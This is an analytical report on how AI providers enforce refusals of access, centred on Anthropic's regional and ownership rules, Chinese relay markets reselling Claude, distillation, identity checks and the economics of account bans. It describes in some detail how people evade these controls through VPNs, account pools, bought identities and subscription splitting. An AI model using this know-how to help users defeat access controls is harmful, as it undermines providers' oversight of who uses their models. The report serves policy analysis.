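# Enforcing refusals of access to AI models

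## What a refusal of access is and what it has to withstand

A refusal of access is a decision by a provider, the company that developed an AI model, to deny the model or some of its capabilities to a particular person, organisation or region, or for a particular use. Most people use such models through an app or an API, which lets other software send requests to a model running on the provider's or a cloud company's computers. Because these users receive the model's answers but not the model itself, the provider can choose whom to serve and can change that decision later.

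Providers have made such choices since at least 2019, when OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages and shared versions with selected partners. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, describes the restricted releases of 2026 as more a continuation of this practice than a break from it.

### Whom a refusal excludes and what it withholds

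The simplest test is where a customer is based. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, does not offer its commercial services to companies based in China, Russia, North Korea or Iran. In September 2025 it added a test of ownership. CNA's *AI giant Anthropic expands restrictions on Chinese entities* reported that Anthropic would also refuse any entity more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from unsupported regions, wherever that entity operates. Anthropic said some groups had kept using Claude through subsidiaries incorporated in other countries. Such subsidiaries can pass a test of location alone, so Anthropic had to change the rule before it could enforce a refusal against them.

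A provider can also refuse one named customer, usually by closing an existing account, or refuse everyone who is not on an approved list. Anthropic used a list in 2026 for its Mythos model, which it first gave to chosen organisations under a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. The choice matters for enforcement because a list keeps an unknown applicant out until somebody vouches for it, while a rule against particular regions, owners or customers lets the applicant in until somebody finds a reason to refuse it.

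Providers also differ in what they withhold. A provider may withhold the whole model or only some functions. OpenAI, for example, has a separate tier of access for security researchers and firms, called Trusted Access for Cyber. A provider may also sell use of a model freely but withhold its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone who has the file can run without the provider. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) compared four leading models of early 2025. Meta and DeepSeek had published the weights of Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek v3, while OpenAI and Anthropic sold use of GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet without publishing the weights. So even customers whom the provider of a closed model accepts are refused access to its weights.

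A refusal of access depends on who is asking, while a chatbot's refusal to answer depends on what is asked. A company in Iran may not use Claude even to translate a recipe. A model that will not explain how to make a nerve agent should decline whether the question comes from a paying customer or somebody with a stolen account. The two controls also operate in different places. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models in use, lists access control and output filtering as separate mechanisms. It also cites work by Qi and colleagues showing that further training can disable a model's trained safety behaviour. Such training does not affect the provider's account system, which is outside the model. The two controls overlap in programmes for vetted users, where one account may get an answer to a question and another may not. This counts as a refusal of access to a function,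 because it depends on the user's identity.

### One request and the parties that handle it

Suppose a bank buys access to Claude through Google's cloud platform and uses it to run the bank's own assistant, and an analyst at the bank types a question into that assistant. The analyst is the end user, the person who sends the request and receives the answer, regardless of who holds the account. The bank and Google are intermediaries, which means anyone who passes access on.

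The request reaches the bank's software first. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes one such gateway, built for a regulated financial-services company. Employees present only an internal credential. The gateway obtains the credential that the AI vendor accepts, records which person or application used it, and never gives it to the employee. It checks each request made on a person's behalf against that person's current position in the company, and it blocks the request if the access check breaks down. A bank with such a gateway can identify the analyst by name and end her access without affecting her colleagues' access.

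Google, next in line, holds the bank's account and bills it. It can restrict a model by project and by region, or close the account. But it can't tell the analyst's requests from the rest of the bank's traffic unless the bank passes along her identity. Cloud companies also add their own rules, so a request has to satisfy both Google's and the model provider's. According to Ansari, Google's platform logs prompts and responses for 60 days for certain designated models, including Claude Mythos and Fable, regardless of the model provider's own data retention practice. It also checks pictures sent to Claude with a separate filter for suspected child-abuse images.

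Anthropic can set limits for an organisation or one of its workspaces when the customer buys directly, and Anthropic's usage policy lets it slow, suspend and finally terminate access. It can be less sure who is using its models through other channels. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, a summary of the risk warnings in the company's stock-market filing, reports that Anthropic admits customer verification varies by access channel, which may limit its ability to keep malicious users out.

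A relay is an unauthorised service that forwards refused users' requests through accounts the provider has accepted. To the provider, it can look much like the bank, because both put many people behind one credential. But the bank would name the analyst if Anthropic had good reason to ask, while the relay's operator earns money by not naming its users. Those users also lose some privacy protection. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that a provider's promise not to keep prompts does not cover the logs of a service in between.

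Three authorised intermediaries, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. They bill the customer, keep a fee and pass on the rest. The percentages come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October ahead of its stock-market listing, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* gives half-year revenue as $16.3 billion, so about $7.8 billion came through the three companies.

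The 48% measures how far Anthropic depends on others to know its customers, not how much use escapes control. Cloud companies may know their corporate clients very well, and some of Anthropic's direct customers build products on Claude for users Anthropic never deals with. But the fee gives cloud companies a reason to keep customers. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) put it at about 16 cents for every dollar of cloud sales in 2025, which a cloud company gives up whenever it turns a buyer away.

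### Four ways a refusal fails

A refused party can pose as an accepted one. Some users in China reach American chatbots through a VPN, a service that disguises where a connection comes from. Others may give a false name, or set up a company and leave its real owner off the application. The provider serves them as permitted customers until it learns otherwise. After it closes the account, the same person can apply again under another identity.

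An accepted party can pass access on, as when a contractor shares a login or a relay resells what it bought. The account holder may be exactly who it claims to be, so checking its identity more closely does not help. Providers try to extend the refusal to downstream users by contract. For example, Anthropic's data agreement for schools binds both the customer and its users to the policy on supported regions and obliges the customer to cooperate with reasonable requests for information. These terms work with a school, but with a customer who set out to resell access, they give Anthropic little beyond grounds for closing the account, which also cuts off any legitimate users behind it.

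A refused company can build a substitute for the model through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. It needs access only until it has collected enough outputs. Ending its access stops further collection, but the company keeps the outputs it already has and any model it trains on them.

The weights can also leave the provider's control through theft, a leak or a recipient who passes them along. Solaiman and colleagues note that a model running on a user's own hardware is hard or impossible to monitor, and that developers who keep their weights closed cite the difficulty of revoking access as a reason. Someone who obtains the weights still needs hardware to run them. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that running the largest version of Llama 3.1 required at least $200,000 worth of graphics processors, even at reduced numerical precision and before the cost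 of servers. A state or a well-funded laboratory could use a leaked model of that size immediately, but a hobbyist could do little with it without renting machines. Some small models, however, run on a personal computer.

When someone gets access through impersonation or resale, the model still runs on computers that the provider or its partners control, so they can cut off that access once they discover it. A distilled copy or a leaked file runs elsewhere, and closing accounts does not stop it, so nearly all the useful work has to happen before the model is distilled or leaked.

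### What enforcement needs

Enforcement starts with identifying the end user. The usual template is the know-your-customer (KYC) check, which banks developed against money laundering. The firm verifies a client's identity and intentions before it opens the service. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes the same duty for cloud companies that rent out large amounts of computing power, with usage logs tied to each verified customer. Ansari points out that a company renting machines for training is typically large and easy to identify, and its jobs run for a long time, whereas requests for a model's answers arrive in huge numbers, each one small, and software generates many of them. A document check at sign-up establishes who opened the account, but not who is using it later.

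A provider that doesn't know who its users are can be led to cut off more people than a refusal is meant to cover. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models for all foreign nationals. According to RUSI, the company suspended access for every customer to avoid the difficulties of complying.

To detect a breach, the provider must then look at how people use an account and sometimes at what they write. Ansari regards this as legally closer to the surveillance of communications than to financial reporting, and thinks it unsettled whether existing privacy law allows monitoring detailed enough for effective enforcement. Detection also takes time, during which the provider collects money from the rule-breakers. Sostav's *Anthropic могла заработать до $2,3 млрд на нарушителях правил доступа к Claude*, a Russian report based on the newspaper Vedomosti's reading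 of the listing documents, puts Anthropic's revenue from rule-breakers at $1.66 billion to $2.33 billion for January to September 2026, or 5 to 7% of the total. This includes unauthorised resale and use in countries where Claude is not offered. The estimate is second-hand and best treated as an order of magnitude, but even its lower end is a large sum.

Revocation, the ending of access that somebody already has, is technically the easy part as long as the model stays on controlled machines. How precisely a provider can revoke access depends on whom it can identify, so a provider that can see only the bank can only cut off the whole bank. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes tying these elements together for the most capable systems. Users would get these systems only through hosted interfaces or structured agreements, with identity, logging and revocation built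 in, so that somebody is accountable for each use.

Lastly, revocation achieves very little if the user can easily try again. Existing usage tiers make this somewhat harder. By Ansari's figures, Anthropic's lowest tier allows 50 requests a minute and a much higher one allows 4,000, so a heavy user who loses an established account and starts again at the bottom works at one-eightieth of the speed. OpenAI raises a customer's limits as the customer's payments pass thresholds that run from $5 to $1,000. A business can easily afford these sums, and a determined user can run many accounts side by side. Replacing each account should be harder if the check uses up something scarcer than money, such as a real person's identity document or a company with a clean ownership record.

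### Why an imperfect refusal can still be useful

Some refused users will get through, and whether that defeats the refusal depends on its purpose. If the aim is to stop a single harmful act, one working account may be enough to defeat it. Anthropic did not serve China in September 2025, but says it detected a Chinese state-sponsored group that month using Claude Code, its programming tool, to try to break into roughly 30 targets. A few of the intrusions succeeded.

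Many refusals are still useful when they only partly succeed. A few months' delay can give defenders time to repair their systems before attackers have the same model. Making evasion riskier can deter ordinary businesses in particular, because a firm that would gladly build a product on Claude has to reconsider if its access could vanish overnight and a stranger may be reading its prompts. Limiting scale hinders anyone who needs a large volume of outputs, such as a company collecting them for distillation.

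Ansari's ratings of twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying and restricting models in use are consistent with this. He judged thirteen adequate against a user with few resources, six against one with moderate resources, three against a state-level user, and none against a state that runs the model on its own infrastructure. The ratings are one researcher's judgements, based on vendors' documentation rather than attempts to evade the mechanisms, and several of the mechanisms have little to do with who gets access. The steep decline as adversaries get stronger is therefore more credible than any single count.

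There is a case against refusing access at all. Refusal costs the provider money, and an Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the ownership rule would affect revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. It may also speed up the development of alternatives. CNA's report credits the absence of American chatbots from China with spurring the growth of Chinese ones, and RUSI expects restrictions to push other countries towards models with published weights. Nicholas Cook, a lawyer who has worked on AI in China, thought the immediate commercial effect of the ownership rule might be modest, partly because the affected companies were already choosing local models. The objection is strongest where a good substitute exists. Refused users will pay a reseller's mark-up and risk losing the account only if the refused model does something better than the best model they can use openly.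 As that gap closes, the refusal becomes easier to enforce and matters less.

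## Claude in China: a regional refusal and the market that resells access

Claude is popular with software developers in China, where Anthropic does not offer it. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026), a study for the newsletter ChinaTalk, describes the market where they buy access. The sellers are relays, which Chinese developers call transfer stations, and they usually charge much less than Anthropic.

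### What the companies refuse, and why

Anthropic enforces its refusal partly at sign-up, where a new customer needs a phone number, an overseas credit card and a matching billing address. It added its ownership rule in September 2025, and in April 2026 it began asking some users for an identity document and a live photograph. Qian says she can still use Claude in mainland China through a VPN server in Singapore without being asked for either.

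*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI does not offer direct access to its API in China, Russia or Iran, and that the company warns it may suspend the accounts of people who use or resell the API from unsupported countries. The paper also lists OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 among the models that some users cannot access because of high prices, payment barriers and regional restrictions.

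Zhang and colleagues attribute the regional restrictions to legal and security concerns. In a June 2026 letter to US lawmakers, Anthropic described some of its concerns and accused operators linked to the Chinese company Alibaba of copying Claude through its outputs. According to Uren's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (2026), Anthropic warned that such copying would bring Chinese companies closer to the hacking abilities of its Mythos model, help China's army and turn American research spending into a subsidy for competitors. The subsidy complaint is commercial as well as strategic.

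The Chinese government could also act against relays, because its rules require AI services to register and pass a security assessment. According to Qian, the government has little interest in cutting developers off from American models, and most small relays operate without punishment. The risk of punishment grows with the size of the business, so operators have a reason to stay small. This makes Anthropic's task harder, because it has to find many small sellers instead of a few large ones.

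### How the market is organised

A relay forwards its customers' requests from a server outside China and charges in yuan through the payment apps WeChat and Alipay, so customers need neither a VPN nor a foreign credit card.

Most relays depend on other people for their accounts. *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Lenhard, 2026) describes account merchants, who register accounts in bulk, and card merchants, who sell virtual payment cards that pass American and European billing checks. Both supply account pools. A pool's operator combines dozens or hundreds of accounts behind one connection and switches to another account when a provider flags one. The relay buys from the pool, adds a Chinese-language website, billing and customer support, and competes on price. Many operators run both the pool and the relay.

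Some of a relay's customers are resellers, who buy in bulk and sell to individuals on the shopping site Taobao. Qian lists students, professors, hobbyists and tech workers among the end users, along with companies that send internal work through a relay or build the resold model into their own products. Some commercial buyers collect outputs for distillation, but the market is much broader than that.

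Qian writes that when forged documents and faces fail identity checks, agents recruit people in poorer countries to pass the checks in person. She bases this on informal conversations, desk research and the precedent of Worldcoin, a project that identifies its members by their eyes. People in Cambodia and Kenya sold scans of their irises for use with Worldcoin, and the scans traded for under $30.

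This division of labour limits the damage any one ban can do. If Anthropic closes an account, the pool sends the next request through a different one. If Anthropic closes every account a relay holds, the operator can buy more, and Qian says a replacement relay can be running within hours. If the operator gives up, customers can find another relay on public lists that rank them by price and uptime. The account merchants keep their stock and other buyers throughout.

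A new operator doesn't need to write software either. Zhang and colleagues found that 11 of the 17 relays they identified ran on open-source programs, mainly two closely related ones, which businesses also use legitimately to manage their own accounts. Some pools draw on consumer products that other companies have built on the models. If Anthropic closes the account behind such a product, it may punish a software company that has broken no rule and whose product is being misused.

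### How large the market is

The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* reports one occupant's claim that six of about 30 tenants in a Beijing office building sell access to Claude. Team Cymru, a company that tracks malicious activity on the internet, made a much broader count in September 2026. *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the company confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days of scanning data and that its count later rose to more than 80,000. *Team Cymru unmasks shady Chinese proxy network* (Cimpanu, 2026), published the same day, gives a rounded version of the earlier figure, so the two reports do not contradict each other.

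Both figures count servers, and one business can run several. If the larger figure is a running total, it also includes relays that have since closed. The count may also be too low, because Team Cymru's scan probably recognised relays by their software and could have missed much of the market that Lenhard saw. Of the first 10,867 relays, 10,809 ran one of two related programs, while almost all the relays Lenhard examined ran on two other programs. The count is good evidence that there are at least thousands of relays, but weak evidence of how many people use them.

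Team Cymru saw connections from over 4,000 internet addresses in China and Hong Kong to a group of 304 relays hosted in the United States, or about 13 addresses for each relay. Many of these relays may be small, although one address can belong to a whole office or to a reseller. Over eight days in late August, the Chinese and Hong Kong users sent the group about 14 terabytes of data and received more than 7.

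Seventeen relays sent requests directly to Anthropic and uploaded 58 times as much data as they downloaded. Team Cymru thought this could be consistent with large-scale automated querying, but it could not read the prompts. Programming tools can produce a similar imbalance because they send a model large amounts of code and often get a short edit back.

The relays in the first count used 457 different networks, and no hosting company hosted more than about 11% of the relays. Even if one company removed every relay it could find, almost nine-tenths of the market would keep running.

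Payments are also spread across several systems. Chainalysis surveyed 100 relays for *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) and found that 40% accepted cryptocurrency, mostly stablecoins, whose value follows an ordinary currency such as the dollar. The company, which sells tools for tracing such payments, also saw payments from wallets with suspected Chinese links rise in the days after American companies released new models. It could not confirm the cause, but people wanting to try the new models would explain the timing.

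### Prices and the three sources of profit

Providers bill by the token, a fragment of text often shorter than a word. Qian found that relays usually charge one yuan for tokens that cost a dollar from Anthropic, and she puts the discount at 70 to 90%. *Why are the tokens so cheap in China?*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, gives a similar range of one-fifth to one-tenth of the official price. Its author, a Chinese citizen, discloses relying on relays.

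Lenhard found even lower prices, with median discounts of 94 to 98% at the ten cheapest of the 49 relays he tracked. One package offered $3,333 of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan. Lenhard describes this as 13 cents of usage per dollar spent, but it is actually 0.13 yuan per dollar of credit, or roughly two US cents. His wider account of the market calls for some caution because he drew it mainly from one Chinese forum thread, as Willison (2026) points out in a note also titled *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*.

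Qian attributes the low prices to three sources of profit, which Chinese developers compare to making three meals from one fish. The first is reselling cheaply obtained access at a mark-up. An operator can collect the free credit that Anthropic gives new accounts, buy other people's unused allowance, exploit corporate or university discounts, or split one flat-rate subscription among several customers. Some accounts cost the operator almost nothing because somebody opened them with a stolen card, though Qian could not establish what share these make up.

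Subscriptions alone could explain much of the discount. According to the LessWrong post, a $200 monthly subscription can yield tokens worth about $4,000 at Anthropic's API prices. A relay that sold all of them at 10% of the official price would take in $400, twice what it paid. At 5% it would break even, and at the price of Lenhard's cheapest relay it would take in about $88 and lose money. These figures assume that the relay uses the full allowance and keeps the account for the whole month.

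The second source of profit is delivering less than the customer paid for. A relay can answer with a cheaper model and label the output as Claude Opus, or it can charge for more tokens than the request needed. Some extra charges may be accidental. Providers give a large discount on text that an account has recently sent, and a relay that keeps switching accounts loses this discount, so its customers use up their credit faster.

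The third is the sale of logs. Every prompt and answer passes through the relay's server, where the operator can keep a copy. Conversations with programming tools are especially useful for training other models, because they contain real engineering problems and solutions that a human has checked. Qian reports that several Chinese developers describe cheap access as a way to attract customers and the logs as the real business.

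Qian also writes that nobody has verified whether operators systematically collect and sell logs, or who buys them. Collections of Claude's reasoning circulate on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, but their origin is unclear. They might come from relays, but anyone with an ordinary account could have produced them. Later in the article, Qian says that users' data "demonstrably" reaches other markets, which is a stronger claim than her evidence supports. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off* then reported the resale of logs as fact.

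The LessWrong author makes the trade more plausible by reporting that some relays are free, and that programmers use them knowing the operator keeps their conversations as training material. Somebody must think the data is worth the cost of running the service. This doesn't show that paid relays also sell logs, and judging by the subscription sums above, they could charge 10% of the official price without doing so. Qian's view that prices of 10% or even 5% depend on log sales is therefore doubtful at 10% and more convincing at 5%.

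Substitution and log sales also conflict. A request that the relay sends to a cheaper model produces no Claude output, so the operator has no genuine Claude log to sell. To profit twice from the same request, it would have to deceive the log buyer too, by selling the cheaper model's output as Claude's.

### What relay customers receive

Zhang and colleagues, most of them at CISPA, a German research centre for information security, tested whether relays deliver the models they advertise. They began with the published code behind papers from two 2024 research conferences. Of 92 projects that used a model through an API, 21 relied on at least one relay. The team searched other public code for the same relay addresses and repeated the process until it found no new ones, which left it with 17 relays and 187 papers that had used them. Fifteen of the relays were run by individuals whose identities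 were not transparent, and only one of the 17 had a valid company registration.

The team then tested three of these relays between September and December 2025, choosing them for their popularity, accessibility and range of models. It bought access to eight models from OpenAI, Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek, but not to Claude, which gave 24 combinations of relay and model. For each combination, the team compared the relay's answers with those from the official API on tests of mathematics and science. It ran tests of medicine, law and safety on only three models: GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-Chat.

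To identify the model behind a relay, the team used a fingerprinting method called LLMmap, which sends prepared questions and compares the answers with those of known models. Eleven of the 24 combinations failed the test. Two relays sold GPT-5 that looked more like GLM-4-9B, a small Chinese model, and another sold GPT-4o-mini that looked like Qwen2.5-7B, another small Chinese model. On the team's own test systems, LLMmap wrongly flagged systems running the advertised model 3% of the time. At that rate, false alarms should account for less than one of the 24 results.

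In four of the 11 failures, however, the closest match was a larger or newer model than the one advertised, so a failure did not always mean that the customer got something worse. The GLM-4-9B match is also puzzling, because the two relays scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on a mathematics competition, and a model that small should have done far worse. The fingerprint match may be wrong, or the relays may have sent only some requests to the cheaper model.

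The most widely repeated result comes from MedQA, a set of questions from US medical licensing exams. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through the official API and about 37% through the relays. The test covered three relays, and the fingerprint at all three matched Gemini 2.5 Flash. Qian, who says the researchers audited 17 relays, presents the scores as evidence that relays swap models, but Zhang and colleagues think the relays may have served the real model with its extended reasoning switched off or reduced to save money. The three relays' results were almost identical, which could mean that they bought from the same supplier, though the test cannot show this.

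A newer study, *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), does include Claude. It tested 20 relays that offered Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, using factual questions that the genuine models answer correctly and cheaper ones tend to get wrong. Seven of the ten relays that undercut the official price gave noticeably different results for at least one model, as did two of the ten that charged the official price or more. If price made no difference, a gap this large would appear by chance about 7% of the time. Zhang and colleagues found no link between price and accuracy in their smaller sample, so a customer can't count on getting the real model by paying more.

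Wu and colleagues also sent identical requests to the relays and the official APIs and compared the number of input tokens reported. Five relays reported 4,200 to 60,000 more tokens than the official API. At the six relays where the team could see its account balance, the charges matched the reported usage, and one of these relays charged for the extra tokens. The relay may have added text to the request or simply inflated the count. When the team repeated its tests 11 to 18 days later, 7 of 35 combinations of relay and model had changed from passing to failing or the reverse.

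These results also mean that the number of relays, or even the number of requests they handle, overstates how much Claude reaches China. A customer who pays for Claude and gets a cheap Chinese model has been cheated, but that request did not get past Anthropic's refusal.

### When an account pays for itself

Suppose an account costs a relay $20 and brings in $5 a day, with no other expenses. The relay breaks even after four days, so a ban causes it a loss only if it comes sooner. The break-even time is the price of the account divided by its daily income, so the provider can make the business less attractive by banning accounts sooner or by making them more expensive. The table also shows what happens if the relay earns an extra $2 a day from selling logs.

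| Price of the account | Provider bans it after | Result from access alone | Result with log sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 10 days | $30 profit | $50 profit |
| $20 | 3 days | $5 loss | $1 profit |
| $60 | 10 days | $10 loss | $10 profit |
| $60 | 3 days | $45 loss | $39 loss |

More expensive accounts or faster bans alone would turn the relay's profit into a loss, but income from selling logs cancels that loss. It cuts the break-even time from four days to just under three for a $20 account, and from 12 days to between eight and nine for a $60 account. The relay loses money even with log sales only when both changes happen together.

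A relay facing a loss can raise its prices before it closes. Suppose the $5 a day comes from selling at 10% of the official price. A $60 account that lasts three days has to earn $20 a day to break even, so the relay must charge 40% of the official price. Its customers would pay four times as much as before, but still less than Anthropic's permitted customers.

The LessWrong post gives real prices for the same calculation. A $200 subscription that yields $4,000 of tokens a month brings in about $13 a day at 10% of the official price, so it pays for itself after 15 days. At 30%, it takes five days. This fits the post's remark that bans are expensive for operators, partly because Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, flags traffic to the most popular relays.

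Faster bans matter much less when the account cost nothing. A relay that uses free credit or a stolen card profits from the first request, however soon the provider closes the account. The provider has to make such accounts more expensive to open, and an identity check is one way to do so. If a willing stranger's identity cost $30, roughly the top price Qian gives for an iris scan, the $20 account in the example would cost $50, and the relay would need ten days to earn that back. The check would help little if Anthropic took months to notice the relay.

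### Does blocking mainly create markets for evasion?

Qian argues that blocking rarely stops determined users. It makes access more expensive, so anyone who can make it cheaper again can profit. China's internet censorship, for example, produced a thriving trade in VPNs, and in her view every new check by the AI companies leads to a new service that defeats it. Uren also expects the market to adjust to any restriction short of an outright ban, because there is too much money to be made.

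Chinese customers of relays pay less than Anthropic's permitted customers, so enforcement can't be defended on the grounds that it raises the price of access. There is also no sign that the identity checks of April 2026 pushed prices up. Qian reported discounts of 70 to 90% in May, and Lenhard found relays selling at discounts above 90% in late June. This is a weak test, because the two looked at different relays and Anthropic checked only some users, but a serious shortage of accounts should have been visible in the prices.

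The reply is stronger on reliability. Four of the 17 relays that Zhang and colleagues identified had closed by the time they finished their paper. Okta, which sells identity-checking software, warns in its account of the market, *free tokens for sale*, that buyers can lose access mid-task without notice and may get a cheaper model than they ordered. The LessWrong author says many programmers hesitate to put money into services that might shut down at any time. Some operators publish part of their code to win over businesses with privacy requirements, which suggests fear of leaks keeps such businesses away.

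Qian also overstates how much blocking contributes to the market. Wu and colleagues found their relays through English-language searches and sent all their requests from the United States, where nobody needs a relay to reach Claude. Half of those relays advertised prices below the official ones. Cheap subscriptions and free credits create an opportunity for resale wherever the customer lives, so relays could still undercut Anthropic if it opened its service to China.

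Anthropic could therefore weaken the relays without identifying anyone, by giving away less credit and narrowing the gap between its subscription and API prices. Relays would then have to pay more for what they resell. But legitimate subscribers who use most of their allowance would pay more too, and Anthropic would lose a way of attracting customers.

Qian is more convincing about the side effects of blocking. If people do sell their faces to account merchants, they can later find those faces attached to fraudulent bank accounts. Anthropic also can no longer tell who is asking. She goes too far when she says that the relay, rather than the provider, controls how the model runs. Anthropic still processes every request that reaches Claude and can decline to answer a dangerous one. But it can't easily connect individually harmless requests that one person has spread over several relays.

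Nobody has measured how many people in China would use Claude if Anthropic allowed it, or how many have given up and chosen a Chinese model, so the claim that blocking *mainly* creates evasion remains unproven. The available evidence supports only the narrower claim that a determined individual can get Claude cheaply but cannot depend on it. A company with confidential code or a product to keep running takes a bigger risk by getting Claude this way.

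Competition from Chinese models also limits what relays can charge. According to the LessWrong post, the most reputable relays sell a million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.8 for $7.50, while the Chinese model GLM-5.2 costs $4.20 and struggles to compete. If faster bans and more expensive accounts forced those relays to charge $15 or $20, some of their customers would probably switch to GLM, even though the relays would still be cheaper than buying from Anthropic.

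## Identity and ownership checks: Anthropic's tighter rules in 2026

Anthropic can make relays less profitable by closing their accounts sooner and by making new accounts more expensive to open. In 2026 it tried both, with identity checks from April and better detection from August. Its ownership rule of September 2025 instead targets companies that apply under their own names from countries where Anthropic sells Claude.

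### Who counts as owned from a refused region

Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bases the ownership rule on the law in the owner's home country. Anthropic argues that a company under Chinese control may have to share data or cooperate with intelligence services wherever it operates, whatever its staff prefer. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* reports, citing the Financial Times, that the rule could affect ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba.

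Anthropic refuses organisations "whose ownership structures subject them to control from" regions where it does not offer its products. This "includes" entities more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those regions, but is not limited to them, so a company can fall under the rule without having a majority owner there. Press reports mostly reduced the rule to the 50% threshold.

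The wording matters when ownership runs through several companies. Suppose a firm in Shanghai owns 60% of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 60% of a software company in London, and the London company applies to use Claude. If "indirectly" refers to the product of the two stakes, the Shanghai firm owns 36% of the London company (0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36), which is below the threshold. If it refers to control down the chain, Anthropic should refuse the application, because the Shanghai firm can outvote the holding company's other shareholders and the holding company can outvote the London company's.

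Anthropic does not say how to calculate indirect ownership, but its text supports the second reading. The main sentence is about control, which the Shanghai firm has. Anthropic's stated reason for the rule also supports this reading, because a government that can give orders to the Shanghai firm can use the firm's votes to influence the London company, however small the firm's share of the profits. The table applies the same wording to other invented structures.

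| Who owns the London company | Share held from China, by multiplication | Likely result under Anthropic's wording |
|---|---|---|
| A holding company with 60%, itself 60% owned by a Shanghai firm | 36% | Refused because of control |
| A holding company with 60%, itself 90% owned by a Shanghai firm | 54% | Refused on either reading |
| A Shanghai firm with 40% and shares that let it appoint most directors | 40% | Refused because of control |
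| Three unconnected Chinese firms with 20% each | 60% | Refused if Anthropic adds their stakes together |
| One person who lives in Shanghai | 100% | Refused because of control, although the 50% clause mentions only companies |

A test of control also prevents a Chinese parent from escaping the rule by cutting its stake to 49%. But control is harder to check than a percentage, because a company register may list shareholders without showing that they have agreed how to vote or that one of them holds shares for somebody else. In the first example, Anthropic would need reliable records from both Britain and Singapore, and a false entry in either could hide the Shanghai firm.

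Outlook Business' *Anthropic Bars Companies Majority-Owned by Chinese Entities from Buying its AI Services* reports that the rule could also affect customers who reach Claude through a cloud company. The cloud company bills those customers, so Anthropic may also depend on it for their ownership records.

An Anthropic executive expected the rule to reduce revenue by an amount in the low hundreds of millions of dollars and accepted that rivals might win the business, according to Outlook Business. Reuters gives Anthropic's 2025 revenue as nearly $4.6 billion, so a loss of $200 million a year would have been more than 4% of it. Nicholas Cook, a lawyer, thought the immediate commercial effect might be modest. He told AFP that no major US AI company had previously imposed a formal, public ban of this kind, CNA reported.

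### What a passport and a selfie establish

The checks that began in April 2026 apply to selected users. An early version of Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* asks for a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and sometimes a live selfie. An outside company, Persona Identities, runs the check. The selfie should confirm that the person presenting the document is its holder, according to Mobile ID World's *Anthropic Adds Mobile ID Verification for Claude via Persona*, so a stolen passport should not be enough to pass.

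Anthropic said it might ask users to verify their identity when they used certain capabilities, or as part of routine and safety checks. Forrester's *Anthropic's Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* pointed out that Anthropic did not specify the use cases. This lack of detail makes it harder for a relay to avoid the checks, but ordinary customers can't predict them either.

A successful check shows that a real person with a genuine document was present when Persona carried it out, but not who will use the account later. For example, Anthropic's *Where can I access Claude?* lists Cambodia as a permitted location. If someone there is paid to open an account for a relay, the document, the face and the country are all genuine, and only the later use of the account breaks the rules.

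A passport also does not show where its holder lives. Anthropic's regional rule for individuals depends on location, whereas the US order of June 2026 depended on nationality. A Chinese citizen in Toronto may therefore use Claude and a Canadian in Shanghai may not, although their passports would suggest the opposite. Anthropic has to infer location from other evidence, such as the internet address, which a VPN can disguise, or the billing address, which may be false.

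The check makes new accounts more expensive for relays. It could also help Anthropic recognise somebody it has already banned, if Anthropic or Persona compares new documents with old ones.

By 30 August 2026, Anthropic had extended the checks to businesses. That day's version of *Identity verification on Claude* asks an organisation for its legal name, address and registration number, plus its representative's identity document and possibly a selfie. It also tells users to have a phone ready, whereas the earlier version allowed a computer's webcam, and it explicitly rules out expired documents.

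A registration number makes an invented company easier to spot, but it does not identify the owners. To apply its ownership rule, Anthropic would still have to look up the shareholders and then the shareholders' own owners. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* oblige customers to cooperate with reasonable requests for information, including requests to verify their identity and how they use Claude. That should be enough to get an ownership chart from an honest company, but a company that wants to hide its parent can provide a false one.

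### Tighter enforcement and the rules of 12 November

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026), Anthropic says it expanded its systems for detecting violations and restricting accounts during August and September. It then published a revised usage policy. ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, saved a copy on 21 October (*Anthropic API Usage Policy*) that gives the policy's date as 12 November, so customers had at least three weeks to read it before it applied.

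A Russian news report, *Anthropic запретила перепродажу и проксирование доступа к Claude*, identifies two additions. One forbids using stolen or fraudulent payment details or avoiding payment in other ways. Under the other, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* now forbids reselling or forwarding access to Claude by unauthorised means, including through services that use consumer subscriptions or disguise which product is sending the requests. This description closely matches the relays that split subscriptions among their customers.

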